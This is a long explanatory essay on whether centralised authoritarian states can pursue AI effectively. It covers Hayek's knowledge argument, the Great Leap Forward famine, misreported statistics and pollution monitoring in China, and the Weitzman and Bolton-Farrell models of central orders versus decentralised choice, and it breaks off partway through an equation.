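# Can Centralised Authoritarian States Pursue AI Effectively? Strategic Priorities, Local Information and the Record of State Technology Campaigns

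## What is claimed about centralised states, and the terms needed to test it

A centralised state is one whose national leadership takes most of the important decisions itself, through ministries or party bodies, and leaves little to local governments or firms. A strategic priority is a goal that the leadership places ahead of others and protects when resources run short. Observers often credit centralised states with an unusual power to push such priorities through regardless of the harm done locally, but they disagree about whether this is a strength. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, recalls that Sputnik and Yuri Gagarin's flight convinced many people that planned economies might outperform market ones, and that the economist Paul Samuelson expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States. Instead, the Soviet Union collapsed just as the computer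 revolution took off.

The argument has resumed over China and artificial intelligence (AI). Gardels (2026), in *Why China Will Rule AI*, argues that open societies are at a disadvantage, while Frey thinks that tighter party control is already holding China back. Policy now depends on the answer. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI developer Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow their AI work only by as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* takes that passage as its starting point.

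### Three ways of ignoring local information

Suppose the leadership of a centralised state orders every AI laboratory in the country to use a domestic chip. The engineers know that a training run that takes forty days on imported hardware will take sixty on the domestic chip, and that they will have to rewrite some of their software. This case is invented, but it somewhat resembles China's campaign for domestic chips. In this report, "the centre" means the leadership and the bodies that issue its orders. The engineers have local information, which is knowledge of costs, conditions and feasibility that people on the spot have and the centre does not. People who hear of the order will probably say that the centre ignored local information, which could mean three different things.

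The information may never arrive. The laboratory's director wants to keep his post, so each month he reports the number of domestic chips installed and leaves out the sixty days. The political scientist Henry Farrell describes similar behaviour in Programmable Mutter's *Dictators are plagued by information problems too*, drawing on Jeremy Wallace's book about the Chinese state. Officials whose promotion depended heavily on a few summary statistics massaged the figures and tried to shut down channels of complaint that might publicise their failures.

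The minister may also receive the report and disbelieve it. He may think that engineers like foreign equipment and always find something wrong with the domestic kind. *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Friedrich Hayek's polemic against central planning, describes how doubt about an official plan comes to count as disloyalty. It quotes Sidney and Beatrice Webb, who reported that Soviet enterprises treated public doubt about work in progress this way. Where that attitude prevails, the minister learns more about the person who gives a warning than about the chip. It also discourages people from giving the warning, so these two failures probably often occur together.

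Alternatively, the minister may fully accept the engineers' time estimate and still give the order, because a foreign government could cut off the imported chips next year and he would rather have slow chips than none. In this case nothing has gone wrong with the information, and the order can be right even if the engineers are right about the chip.

The three cases look the same to an outsider, who sees the same order and the same unhappy engineers. They differ partly in what would change the minister's mind. If the training run took six hundred days instead of sixty, a minister who had weighed the delay against the risk of an embargo would reconsider, while a minister who never saw the figure, or took it for an excuse, would carry on. A record of harmful orders is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems. It shows that the centre did not do what local people would have done,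 but not whether the centre knew the harm its orders would do.

### Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge

The classic reason for expecting a planner to lack information comes from Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), published a year after the book. Hayek begins by supposing that one mind has all the relevant information, a given system of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means. Finding the best use of resources would then be a problem of pure logic, which economists had already solved. The solution is that the marginal rate of substitution between any two goods or factors must be the same in all their uses. Suppose, for example, that an extra hour of chip time replaces two hours of an engineer's work in one laboratory and five in another. If the first laboratory gives the second an hour of chip time in exchange for three hours of engineering, both gain,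 and such gains remain possible until the two rates are equal.

Hayek objects that nobody ever has these data. They exist as scattered and often contradictory bits of knowledge held by separate people, and much of it concerns what he calls "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include the shipper who makes a living from the empty or half-filled journeys of tramp steamers, and the person who knows of a machine that stands idle part of the day. Such knowledge is hard to pass on to a planner through statistics. Compiling them means lumping together items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and the decision may depend on exactly those particulars. The planner therefore has to find some way of leaving such decisions to the "man on the spot".

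The man on the spot still needs to know something about everyone else's circumstances, and Hayek argues that he can get this information from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or a new use has appeared. People who make things from tin or sell substitutes for it adjust too, most of them without knowing the cause.

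Hayek concedes that a body of well-chosen experts may command the best scientific knowledge available, although somebody still has to choose the experts. A national committee of good AI researchers might well judge which training methods are sound, but it is much less likely to know which data centre has idle machines this week. The domestic chip case shows a similar difference. "Sixty days" fits in a report, but the fact that one team employs somebody who has ported this kind of software before probably does not. So even the minister who believes his engineers receives only part of what they know, and he may underestimate the drawbacks he has decided to accept.

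Hayek's argument about knowledge applies to central planning under any form of government. He says the dispute is about whether one authority plans for the whole economic system or many people plan separately. An elected government that tried to direct an entire economy would lack the same knowledge, while an unelected one that left firms to their own plans would avoid much of the difficulty. Hayek connected planning with dictatorship in a separate argument, made earlier in *The Road to Serfdom*. He argued that parliaments cannot agree on a single plan for everything, and that their failure leads to calls for an "economic dictator". That political prediction could be false without affecting the argument about knowledge.

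### Autocracy and centralisation

An autocracy, or authoritarian state, is a state whose citizens cannot remove its leaders in free elections. Centralisation is the extent to which the central government makes decisions that local governments or firms could make. The two vary independently, and there have been centralised and decentralised examples of both autocracies and democracies.

The Soviet Union was a centralised autocracy. Its answer to Silicon Valley was Zelenograd, a town on the edge of Moscow where, in Frey's account, government officials controlled innovation from above. Silicon Valley developed in a decentralised democracy, where inventors moved between start-ups that ran many experiments at once. Post-war France was a democracy in which the government set economic targets to coordinate investment, a system called indicative planning. French planners relied more on guidance than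 on commands, so France counts as centralised only by comparison with the United States. Frey thinks the system worked while technology advanced in predictable steps, but that the planners could not cope with computers. If he is right, central direction was a handicap in both France and the Soviet Union, although only the Soviet Union was an autocracy. This suggests that centralisation, rather than autocracy, was the problem, but two countries that differed in so many other ways cannot prove it.

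China is hard to classify as either centralised or decentralised. *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development* (Xu, 2011) calls it a "regionally decentralized authoritarian system", in which the centre controls appointments while subnational governments run most of the economy and may divert or resist central policy. Later figures fit that description. *The Consequences of Policy Centralization in China*, a research brief from Stanford's SCCEI, summarises a study in which Kaicheng Luo, Shaoda Wang and David Yang traced policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020. About 80 per cent of the policies began with local governments. After 2013 the share of central policies in a typical locality's portfolio rose from about 30 to over 40 per cent, so China has become more centralised but not fully so. However, the study's count gives a school lunch scheme as much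 weight as a semiconductor programme, so the centre could leave most policies alone and still control the few that it cares about.

Autocracy may damage the flow of information beyond any damage centralisation does. The economics writer Noah Smith has suggested that closed societies may instead have an advantage, because when information is cheap they avoid the effort that open societies waste competing over it. Farrell replies in Programmable Mutter that Chinese officials also compete wastefully, though less visibly, and that there is not yet the comparative research to say which system handles information better.

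### What would count as success

"Effective" is as hard to pin down as "ignore". In the chip example, the minister can claim success if every laboratory has switched by December, because he has met his target. A stricter standard is whether he met it at a justified opportunity cost, meaning what the same resources would have produced elsewhere. In this case, that is the models the laboratories would have trained in the lost days. A third standard is whether the country has reached the world frontier.

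An effort can pass one of these tests and fail another. SCCEI reports that central directives pushed wind farms into Chinese provinces with poor wind, where many became "ghost farms". Building them met a construction target but largely wasted the money. Sputnik reached the frontier, but that does not show that the Soviet Union had no better use for its engineers. Reuters' commentary *China backseat driving risks sending AI off course* blames decades of central industrial planning for chronic overcapacity and price wars, but also gives it some credit for world-class companies such as the electric-car maker BYD. Both judgements can be true because they rest on different standards.

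Whether centralisation is "justified" also depends on whose priorities are used to judge it. Luo, Wang and Yang estimate that the costs of China's recent centralisation exceed its benefits by more than four to one, and they measure the poor fit of central policies in lost output, exports and patents. They also find that the central government gives more weight than local governments to national security, including industries that American export controls target. A leadership that values secure supply would weigh the costs and benefits differently, but citizens, who bear the costs, might prefer the economists' assessment.

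### The AI terms

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given date, so a country can improve steadily and still fall behind the frontier. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary and there is no agreed test for it. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, which passes on some of the stronger model's ability at a lower cost. It is a tool for fast following, which means reaching a capability soon after others have shown that it is possible and roughly how to do it.

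The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* estimates that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months and that the United States has about seven times as much compute. China leads in building generating capacity, with nearly 2,000 gigawatts added since 2020 against roughly 200 in the United States. Electricity is only a resource, though, and Qian complains that claims of a Chinese lead repeatedly mistake resources for capabilities and ambitions for achievements. On these figures China is behind the frontier, but whether it is also behind its own target depends on what that target is. A government that mainly wants better factories may be content with models that are several months old.

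### The argument in five premises

The claim that a centralised state will drive AI forward regardless of local cost is really several claims:

1. The centre can impose a priority against local objections.
2. Doing so discards information that local people hold.
3. The loss is sometimes smaller than the gain in speed and coordination.
4. AI development is a goal of this kind.
5. The leadership has chosen it.

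Hayek's own work gives some support to the idea that the loss is sometimes worth accepting. *The Road to Serfdom* contrasts the economic planner, who must choose between the competing needs of different people, with a general, who has a single supreme goal and can devote everything under his command to it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that Hayek would have let governments temporarily suspend freedoms in "war and other temporary disasters". A campaign, meaning a concentrated state effort backed by targets, money and political pressure, resembles the general's task more than the planner's. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a general with a single goal doesn't have to weigh ends against each other but still needs local knowledge, such as which bridge will hold his tanks. Economists have since built formal models of when it is better to overrule the people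 who have that knowledge.

Whether AI is that sort of goal depends partly on how much is already known about how to reach it. Frey argues that central bureaucracies are good at exploiting existing technologies and that decentralised systems are better at pioneering new ones. He quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who thinks AGI may need "several more innovations". A campaign looks suited to building data centres but may not be suited to finding those innovations.

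The term "AI" is too broad to describe what the leadership has chosen, because a government can spend heavily on many applications of AI without having decided to build AGI. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) describes AI as a national priority and lists its uses in industrial automation, logistics, financial services and the armed forces. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese leaders in an earlier phase of heavy state planning understood AI mainly through specific applications such as computer vision for surveillance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports evidence that the American story of a race misrepresents China's aims.

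The reassuring conclusion, that centralised states will waste their effort on AI, holds only if the centre can impose its priorities, if it loses information by doing so, and if AI is the wrong kind of goal to pursue this way. The alarming conclusion, that they will push ahead with AI whatever the losses, can hold even if everything said about lost information is true. It requires that the gain outweigh the loss, that AI be a suitable goal, and that the leadership have chosen it. This is why the two camps so often talk past each other. People who think the leadership will accept enormous waste aren't reassured by more ghost wind farms, and another speech in Beijing about AI doesn't worry those who expect the money to be misspent. Both camps assume that the centre gets its way. If laboratories and provincial governments can quietly evade the order about the chip, neither conclusion follows.

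Another ground for alarm does not depend on the state forcing anything through. Lind (2025), in *How China achieved innovation without freedom*, recalls a scholarly consensus that authoritarian rule and innovation do not mix. The political scientist Samuel Huntington called the supposed trap the "king's dilemma", in which a ruler who keeps tight control stifles growth and one who loosens it may lose power. Chatham House argues that China escaped by combining political control with selective openness, including a large private sector and scientists who could travel and join research networks abroad. In the terms used here, that means an autocracy innovated by limiting centralisation. Frey, who is far less impressed by China's prospects, agrees that its most innovative firms tend to lack strong political connections, and gives the AI start-up DeepSeek as an example. If they are right, a campaign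 that overrode the laboratories could damage what made China a serious competitor.

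## Why local information fails to reach an autocrat

In any large organisation, some bad news never reaches the top. The laboratory director who leaves the sixty days out of his monthly report could work for a private company or for a ministry in a democracy. The claim about autocracies must therefore be that they lose more of this news or notice the loss later.

Fear is the most obvious cause. Yang (2024), in *China*, a survey of research on the country's political economy, writes that under Mao Zedong even a private remark to a relative could lead to persecution, so citizens kept their complaints to themselves. Local officials were also afraid, and some exaggerated how well things were going in order to look loyal. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, from the Becker Friedman Institute, describes a more extreme case in the Soviet Union, which executed the civil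 servants who ran the 1937 census because their findings were unsatisfactory.

Ambition, like fear, can keep accurate local information from reaching the centre. In China's reform era, party secretaries have competed for promotion with others of the same rank in their province, and those whose localities grow faster are more likely to rise. Yang credits Hongbin Li and Li-an Zhou with first documenting this pattern, among provincial leaders who served between 1979 and 1995. Wallace's book describes how some officials manipulated their figures, but even honestly reported growth can mislead the centre. Farrell notes in Programmable Mutter that building housing was a quick way to increase local output, even where few people wanted the flats, and that an ambitious official could expect to move on before anybody had to pay for them.

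A minister in a democracy can check such reports against other sources. A newspaper may investigate the empty flats, and an opposition candidate has reason to talk about them. Censorship removes these checks, which leaves the centre dependent on the officials whose work it is trying to judge.

A ruler who understands all this might promise not to punish honest reports, but nobody can hold him to it. Yang describes this as a general weakness of autocracy, in which rulers cannot credibly promise supporters, soldiers or investors that they will not later use their power against them. The same problem faces people who bring bad news. The laboratory director has to guess whether the minister will keep his promise after a report that embarrasses someone powerful, and if he guesses wrong, he has no independent court or newspaper to turn to.

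### Why a dictator might tolerate a free press

*Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, a 2009 paper by the economists Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, models a dictator who needs officials to govern well but cannot see for himself whether they do. Free media would give him this information, so he could reward good officials and dismiss bad ones. But citizens would also learn how badly the country is run, which would make it easier for them to organise against him. He therefore permits press freedom only as long as the gain from better officials exceeds the added risk of losing power.

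A ruler who lives off oil revenue depends less on competent officials, so he gains less from a free press. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin found that media are less free in oil-rich countries, especially undemocratic ones. A government that needs a productive economy has more reason to tolerate bad news, and one that wants advanced technology presumably does too.

China has looked for ways to get local information without the political risk. Yang points out that the government has tolerated millions of politically sensitive social media posts, thousands of street protests a year and competitive village elections, although it could stop all of them. Posts help it identify corrupt local officials, and protests show where grievances are building. But censors quickly remove posts that could mobilise large protests or expose major scandals at the centre. A complaint about a county official therefore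 has a better chance of getting through than a complaint about the central leadership. This is a serious gap for strategic priorities, because they are the leadership's own policies.

### The Great Leap Forward

Mao began the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialise China rapidly and collectivise its farming. In the familiar account, local leaders reported enormous harvests that did not exist, the state took grain based on those reports, and the villages starved. The famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people. The central government blamed local leaders for exaggerating. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) accept that exaggeration happened but argue that it cannot explain which places suffered most.

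Meng and colleagues calculate that after the state had taken its share of China's 1959 harvest, the countryside still held about 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimate that people needed 804 to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy child development. Official figures may overstate the food available, but the state would have had to take 73 per cent of the harvest, several times what it reported taking, to push the rural average below the survival level. There was enough food on average, so some areas must have had far less than others.

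Across 19 provinces, Meng and colleagues found that those producing more grain per person had higher death rates during the famine, the opposite of what one would expect. In ordinary years, grain production per person and mortality were unrelated. During the famine, a province one standard deviation more productive had, on average, a death rate about half a standard deviation higher.

False statistics could have produced this pattern if the hardest-hit provinces had also exaggerated most. To rule that out, the economists estimated each province's harvest from its weather, soil suitability, land area and population, based on how these related to output in years outside the Great Leap. They also looked at 511 counties, using the number of people in the 1990 census born in each year to gauge the famine's severity. Counties with better conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors born in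 the famine years. The economists also found that productive provinces had, if anything, pursued the Great Leap less zealously than others.

Meng and colleagues attribute this to the way the state set its grain quotas. Officials fixed each region's quota in advance, based on its expected harvest, and took a larger share from productive regions. They illustrate the effect with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. Harvests are normal four years in five and 20 per cent lower in the fifth. The government knows these odds and sets fixed quotas that give everyone the same amount on average.

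| Tons of food | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Expected harvest | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | gives 106 | gives 29 | receives 134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year, the country has 336 tons of grain and needs 300. Yet Region A, which has the best land, falls below subsistence because its harvest dropped by the most tons and its quota stayed the same. Nobody lied or misjudged the odds. Dividing the harvest equally would have given each region 112 tons, but the officials would have needed to know the size of the harvest before they collected the grain.

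In reality they knew much less. It often took them more than a year to establish how large a harvest had been, so they worked from figures at least two years old. Meng and colleagues reconstruct the expected harvest per person as

P̂ₜ = (1 + ḡ)² × Pₜ₋₂

where Pₜ₋₂ is the harvest two years earlier and ḡ is the average growth rate over the three most recent years for which figures existed. In other words, officials took the last harvest they had checked and assumed two more years of growth at the usual pace. The amount by which this exceeds the actual harvest is the production gap. Mortality was roughly flat where the harvest met expectations and rose as the shortfall grew. On this basis the economists attribute 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths to the quota system, depending on what else they control for. They call the calculation crude, and it leaves more than half the deaths to other causes.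 Another study that they cite, by James Kung and Shuo Chen, attributes about 16 per cent to radical provincial leaders who took more grain.

Dishonest reports still mattered in two ways. Exaggerated reports of earlier harvests could have raised the expected harvest if the auditors failed to catch them. Villages had also long under-reported their harvests to keep grain for themselves, so a government that adjusted quotas to match local reports would have given every village a reason to claim a bad year. Meng and colleagues suggest that fixed quotas protected the centre from this. If so, officials who could not trust local reports set quotas that even an accurate report could not change.

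Politics lengthened the delay. The purges of 1957 had removed many of the statisticians who would have estimated the 1959 harvest. Mao cut meetings of the Standing Committee, the small group that made nearly all decisions on grain, from two a week to six a year. In July 1959, months before officials collected the autumn grain, the defence minister Peng Dehuai warned a party meeting at Lushan about the danger of famine. Other leaders either did not believe him or thought any shortage came from lax enforcement of collective farming. Mao had Peng dismissed. Mortality peaked in the spring of 1960, but the government did not respond systematically until that summer. It ended the famine only in 1961, when it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside.

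Two of the failures from the chip example occurred here. Most harvest figures arrived too late to be useful, and the leadership disbelieved Peng's warning, which did arrive in time. Autocracy explains the disbelief better than it explains the slow figures. A democracy that tried to plan the whole grain supply with China's roads and telephones would also have worked from old numbers, though its newspapers and opposition parties would probably have forced it to change course sooner.

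### Two measurements of false reporting

China in 1959 was an extreme case of exaggeration, and researchers have since tried to measure more ordinary cases. Martinez (2022), summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute, used satellite images of night-time lights, which grow with economic activity and are hard to fake. He compared the growth of lights with official growth in gross domestic product (GDP) in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more economic growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so a true rate of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent.

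The difference remained when Martinez allowed for economic structure and level of development, which counts against innocent explanations such as autocracies having industries that use less light. It was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate. He adds in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* that the exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption. Trade figures, which other countries can check against their own, look normal, as one would expect if the manipulation were deliberate.

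Martinez, however, measured the figures that governments publish, and a ruler may publish a false figure while privately knowing the correct one. China's former premier Li Keqiang allegedly admitted that the country's official GDP figures were unreliable, which suggests that the centre is not always fooled by them. Showing that false figures mislead the centre requires a case in which it obtained better ones and found a difference.

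Air pollution is one such case. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied what happened when China automated its air monitors, which made it harder for local officials to alter the readings. According to the American Economic Association, they used news reports to date the change in each of 123 cities, which had 654 monitoring stations between them. They then compared readings from just before and just after that date. Factories and traffic do not change overnight, so a sudden jump on the day of automation would most likely come from a change in reporting. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35 per cent at once and stayed higher. Under-reporting had been worse in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air, so the central government had been most misinformed about the places with the worst pollution.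 Residents had also been misled, and online searches for face masks and air filters increased after the change.

Elected governments also misreport. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 air monitors in the United States and found 14 metropolitan areas where groups of monitors seemed to have been switched off strategically. Chan and co-authors found that democratic governments overstate growth too, and that voter support for them tends to rise afterwards. Martinez's 35 per cent estimate shows that the problem is still larger in autocracies.

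### Inspectors, petitions and sensors

The air monitors can also be used to argue that an autocrat can get better local information without a free press. The central government suspected that its data was bad, installed machines and got better data. Autocrats have built many such substitutes. They send inspectors, as China did when it audited harvests. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, writes internal reports that only officials may read, which give the leadership a little of what a newspaper would provide without informing the public. Citizens can complain about a polluting factory publicly or privately, and *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2022) describes a nationwide experiment designed to compare the two. The difference matters because the office that receives a private complaint may be the one that let the factory pollute, and nobody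 else will know if it discards the complaint.

Another reply is that the centre may not need much local information. Yang argues that if Beijing cares mainly about growth, it can measure growth, promote the officials who deliver it and leave the methods to them, since they know local conditions and have a reason to use that knowledge. This works only for goals that the centre can measure, and each additional goal complicates it. Beijing also blocks the promotion of officials who fail to contain protests, which gives officials a strong motive to suppress the same protests that the centre tolerates as a source of information.

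Sensors have remained fairly reliable, although officials have adapted to them. The central government later took the monitoring stations away from local governments and hired six private companies to run them. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that local governments then began buying other services from the company running their monitors. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. After a contract, reported levels of fine particulate matter (PM2.5) fell by 6 per cent, while satellite measurements showed no change. They also found that officials' hopes of promotion drove the deals.

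Officials can also clean up only the air around a sensor, without tampering with its readings. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, found that pollution next to automated monitors fell by 3.2 per cent compared with places farther away. The University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient* describes a similar problem in rivers. From 2003 the central government used readings from water stations when deciding whom to promote. A station detects only pollution from upstream, so officials had a reason to be strict with factories just above it and lenient with those below.

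These distortions look small beside the 35 per cent jump that came with automation. The comparison is rough, because the studies cover different pollutants and places, but it suggests that the machines left the centre much better informed. They work because dust is easy to measure, and no comparable instrument can detect whether an engineer thinks a project will fail.

### Whether AI repairs the problem

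A central ministry could use AI to compare every county's reported growth with its freight traffic, electricity use and night-time light measured by satellite, and send inspectors wherever the figures do not match. An official who wanted to exaggerate growth would then have to falsify several records, some of which he does not control.

AI may also weaken the trade-off that Egorov, Guriev and Sonin described. Yang gives the example of WeChat, China's main messaging service, which can delete a message on its own servers before the recipient sees it, without telling the sender. Because people often do not know which messages trigger the censorship, they have less reason to censor themselves, so the state can keep learning what they think from messages that their friends never receive. Image recognition has extended this kind of filtering to pictures and videos. The government thus gets some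 of the information that a free press would give it, with less risk that citizens will use it to organise.

Farrell and the political scientists Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace made the opposing argument in a 2022 essay, *Spirals of Delusion*. They warn that a model trained on distorted data will reproduce the distortion for the leader. He may then trust the model more than his officials, because it seems to have no career to protect. Suppose, for example, that a ministry had trained a model on the air readings from before automation and used it to decide where to send inspectors. Cities with dirty air had under-reported the most, so the model would have directed inspectors away from some of the places that needed them. Adding 35 per cent to every reading would not have helped, because the size of the error varied from city to city. More data of the same kind would have made the ministry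 more confident without correcting the error.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different data. AI should help where its data come from satellites or machines that officials cannot easily influence, and do harm where it learns from officials' reports. Language models are a harder case because they learn from what people write, and Chinese censors remove some of it. Yang acknowledges that Chinese social media may contain too little text on sensitive subjects, but notes that developers can partly fill the gap with Chinese-language posts from uncensored platforms such as Facebook and X. But China's internet controls keep most of the population off those platforms, so the people who post there are unlikely to be typical. A model may learn about Tiananmen Square from their posts, but probably not about a badly run factory in Gansu.

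AI can also deprive the centre of information it used to receive. Yang cites research by Martin Beraja and co-authors, who found that local unrest declined after Chinese police acquired facial recognition software. Police can use the software to predict where crowds will form and to identify people who join them, which deters others from coming. This is a success for the government, but if the centre learns from protests where local officials are failing, Beijing can no longer tell whether the residents of a quiet city are content or afraid of the cameras.

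A better forecast can still be dangerous to deliver. An analyst whose model predicts that one of the leader's favourite projects will fail has to decide whether to tell him. Peng Dehuai was defence minister and a famous general, yet he lost his post for giving his warning.

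## When overriding local information is the better decision

The minister who would rather have slow chips than none may be right to overrule his engineers, and two economic models help show when. Both assume that the centre wants the best overall result and knows it lacks information about local costs, so they leave out the effects of fear, flattery and ambition.

### Ordering an amount or naming a price

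In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman considers a centre that wants a producer to make something but is unsure what it will cost. The centre can order a fixed amount, or it can set a price and let the producer decide how much to make. If the centre knew all the costs and benefits, both methods would work equally well, because it could either order the right amount or set a price that led the producer to choose it.

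Setting a price and ordering a quantity have different effects when costs are uncertain. A producer who faces a fixed price makes less if his costs turn out high and more if they turn out low, so his local information affects output. A producer under an order makes the same amount either way. The order overrides what he knows about how much is worth making, but he can still use what he knows about how to make it cheaply.

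Suppose the ministry wants a manufacturer to produce domestic chips. It estimates that, at 100 batches, one more batch would both cost and be worth 10 million yuan, which makes 100 the right target. It can order 100 batches or offer 10 million yuan for each one. Each extra batch costs 1 million yuan more than the last, because the manufacturer has to use older machines and more overtime. The ministry's cost estimate is off by 2 million yuan and is equally likely to be too high or too low.

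Weitzman finds that the expected advantage of naming a price over giving an order is

Δ = σ²(c − b) / (2c²)

Here σ² is the variance of the cost shock, or the average squared error in the centre's estimate of what one more unit costs. The slope of marginal cost, c, is how much the cost of one more unit rises with each unit made. In the example, σ² is 2², or 4, and c is 1. How steeply marginal benefit falls is given by b, the drop in the value of one more unit with each unit made. The price is better than the order if Δ is positive and worse if it is negative.

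If b is 3, Δ is 4 × (1 − 3) / 2 = −4, so the order is better by 4 million yuan. If b is 0.5, Δ is 4 × (1 − 0.5) / 2 = +1, so the price is better by 1 million yuan.

Working through the batches gives the same numbers. Suppose costs turn out 2 million higher than expected. A manufacturer who is paid 10 million per batch stops at 98, because each further batch would cost more than he receives. The two batches he doesn't make would have cost about 11 million each, or 22 million in total. When b is 3, they would have been worth 26 million, so the country loses 4 million. When b is 0.5, they would have been worth only 21 million, so the country saves 1 million. If costs turn out lower than expected, he makes 102 batches, and the country again loses 4 million when b is 3 and gains 1 million when b is 0.5.

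Neither method produces exactly the right amount. With high costs and b at 3, the best output would have been 99.5 batches, which is closer to the 100 produced under the order than to the 98 produced under the price. With the same costs and b at 0.5, the best output would have been about 98.7 batches, which is closer to 98.

The formula complicates Hayek's argument that dispersed knowledge favours leaving decisions to the man on the spot. The centre's uncertainty about costs, σ², affects how much better one method is than the other, but not which is better. When an order is the better method, greater uncertainty increases its advantage, because a producer left to himself would stray further from the target.

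### Why a threshold favours orders

b is large when falling slightly short of the target does great harm and exceeding it does little good. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines and military units to supply the aircraft would be inefficient, since some could spare a plane far more cheaply than others. Offering a price per flight would get each flight from whoever could provide it most cheaply, but it might produce too few flights, and people would die. His other examples include the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. The atomic bomb is also a threshold goal, because an unfinished bomb deters nobody. It is much less clear whether AI's benefits have a threshold.

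Goods that have to fit together can create a threshold too. Weitzman imagines a large organisation, such as General Motors or Soviet industry, that runs short of a specialised ball bearing. The machines that need the bearings stand idle, as do the factories waiting for those machines, and the loss far exceeds the price of the bearings. Surplus bearings just go into storage. The threshold becomes less sharp if the organisation can import bearings or has time to redesign the machine. A country under embargo therefore has a better case for central orders than one that can buy what it lacks abroad, though the case weakens as it finds substitutes.

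An embargo may also strengthen the case for orders if it makes imported equipment scarce, because domestic chips then become more expensive to produce just as they become more valuable. A manufacturer who responds only to his own costs would cut production when the chips are worth more. Suppose that in the earlier example, whenever costs rise or fall by 2 million yuan, the value of a batch does too. With b at 0.5, the price's advantage of 1 million over an order becomes a disadvantage of 3 million.

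Setting a price also works better when there are more manufacturers. If their costs vary independently, some will be high when others are low, so total output at a fixed price is steadier. The price also shifts work towards whichever manufacturers turn out to be cheapest, which fixed quotas cannot do. If total costs otherwise stay the same and b is 3, the order's advantage falls from 4 million with one manufacturer to 1 million with two, and disappears with three. With four or more, the price is better. Adding manufacturers helps much less if they all use the same technology, since their costs will probably rise and fall together.

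The centre can sometimes enforce a threshold without deciding who does what. Weitzman mentions a proposal by John Dales to fix total pollution by command and let firms trade the right to pollute. Similarly, the ministry could require 100 batches in total and let manufacturers buy and sell their shares of the work. This would secure the total without overriding local information about who can produce it most cheaply.

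Suppliers can also face a threshold. In the Great Leap Forward, fixed grain quotas protected the cities' food supply but pushed some villages below subsistence. Each ton taken from a hungry village hurts it more than the last, so c is large there too, and an order that ignores a bad harvest can do terrible harm. Weitzman notes that his case for controlling industrial materials by order does not apply to a food crop.

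Large private companies often use orders as well. Weitzman points out that they almost never allocate resources internally by setting prices and letting divisions maximise profit. Ford and General Motors tried this on a small scale and went back to more traditional planning. His impression is that planners will often prefer orders when they are unsure of the slopes, because a badly chosen price can cause a very large error in output.

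### Two firms and one job

Weitzman's model leaves out time, and speed is one of the main advantages claimed for central direction. Bolton and Farrell (1990), in *Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay*, study two firms that could each enter an industry that needs only one. Each firm knows its own cost but not the other's. In every round, a firm can enter or wait, and it cannot recover the cost of entering. If both enter, the second firm's spending is wasted.

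Suppose having the industry is worth 200 to the country. Each firm is equally likely to be cheap, with an entry cost of 10, or expensive, with an entry cost of 80. A firm that enters alone earns 100, but if two enter, competition reduces their earnings to zero.

A cheap firm enters at once, because it has an even chance of being alone and so expects to earn 50, less its cost of 10. An expensive firm would expect to lose 30 by entering at once, so it waits to see whether its rival enters. Decentralisation therefore finds the cheaper firm without anyone reporting a cost. But if both firms are cheap, both enter, and the country pays the entry cost twice. If both are expensive, both wait, and they face the same problem again each round. In the equilibrium that Bolton and Farrell consider, each then enters with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between entering and waiting, which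 here is (100 − 80) / 100, or one in five per round.

At that rate, an average of about 1.8 rounds pass before either firm enters, and there is a one in nine chance that both then enter at the same time. If the government raised a lone entrant's earnings to 120, the average wait would fall to 0.8 rounds, but the chance of duplication would rise to one in five.

A planner could instead pick one of the firms at random and order it to enter. He knows nothing about their costs and will sometimes choose the expensive firm when the other was cheap, but there is no delay and no duplication. The course notes *Bolton Farrell (1990)* (2010) set out the paper's equations for the two arrangements. In slightly different notation, the expected value to the country is

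Planner: V − qL − (1 − q)H

Firms: q²(V − 2L) + 2q(1 − q)(V − L) + (1 − q)²δG

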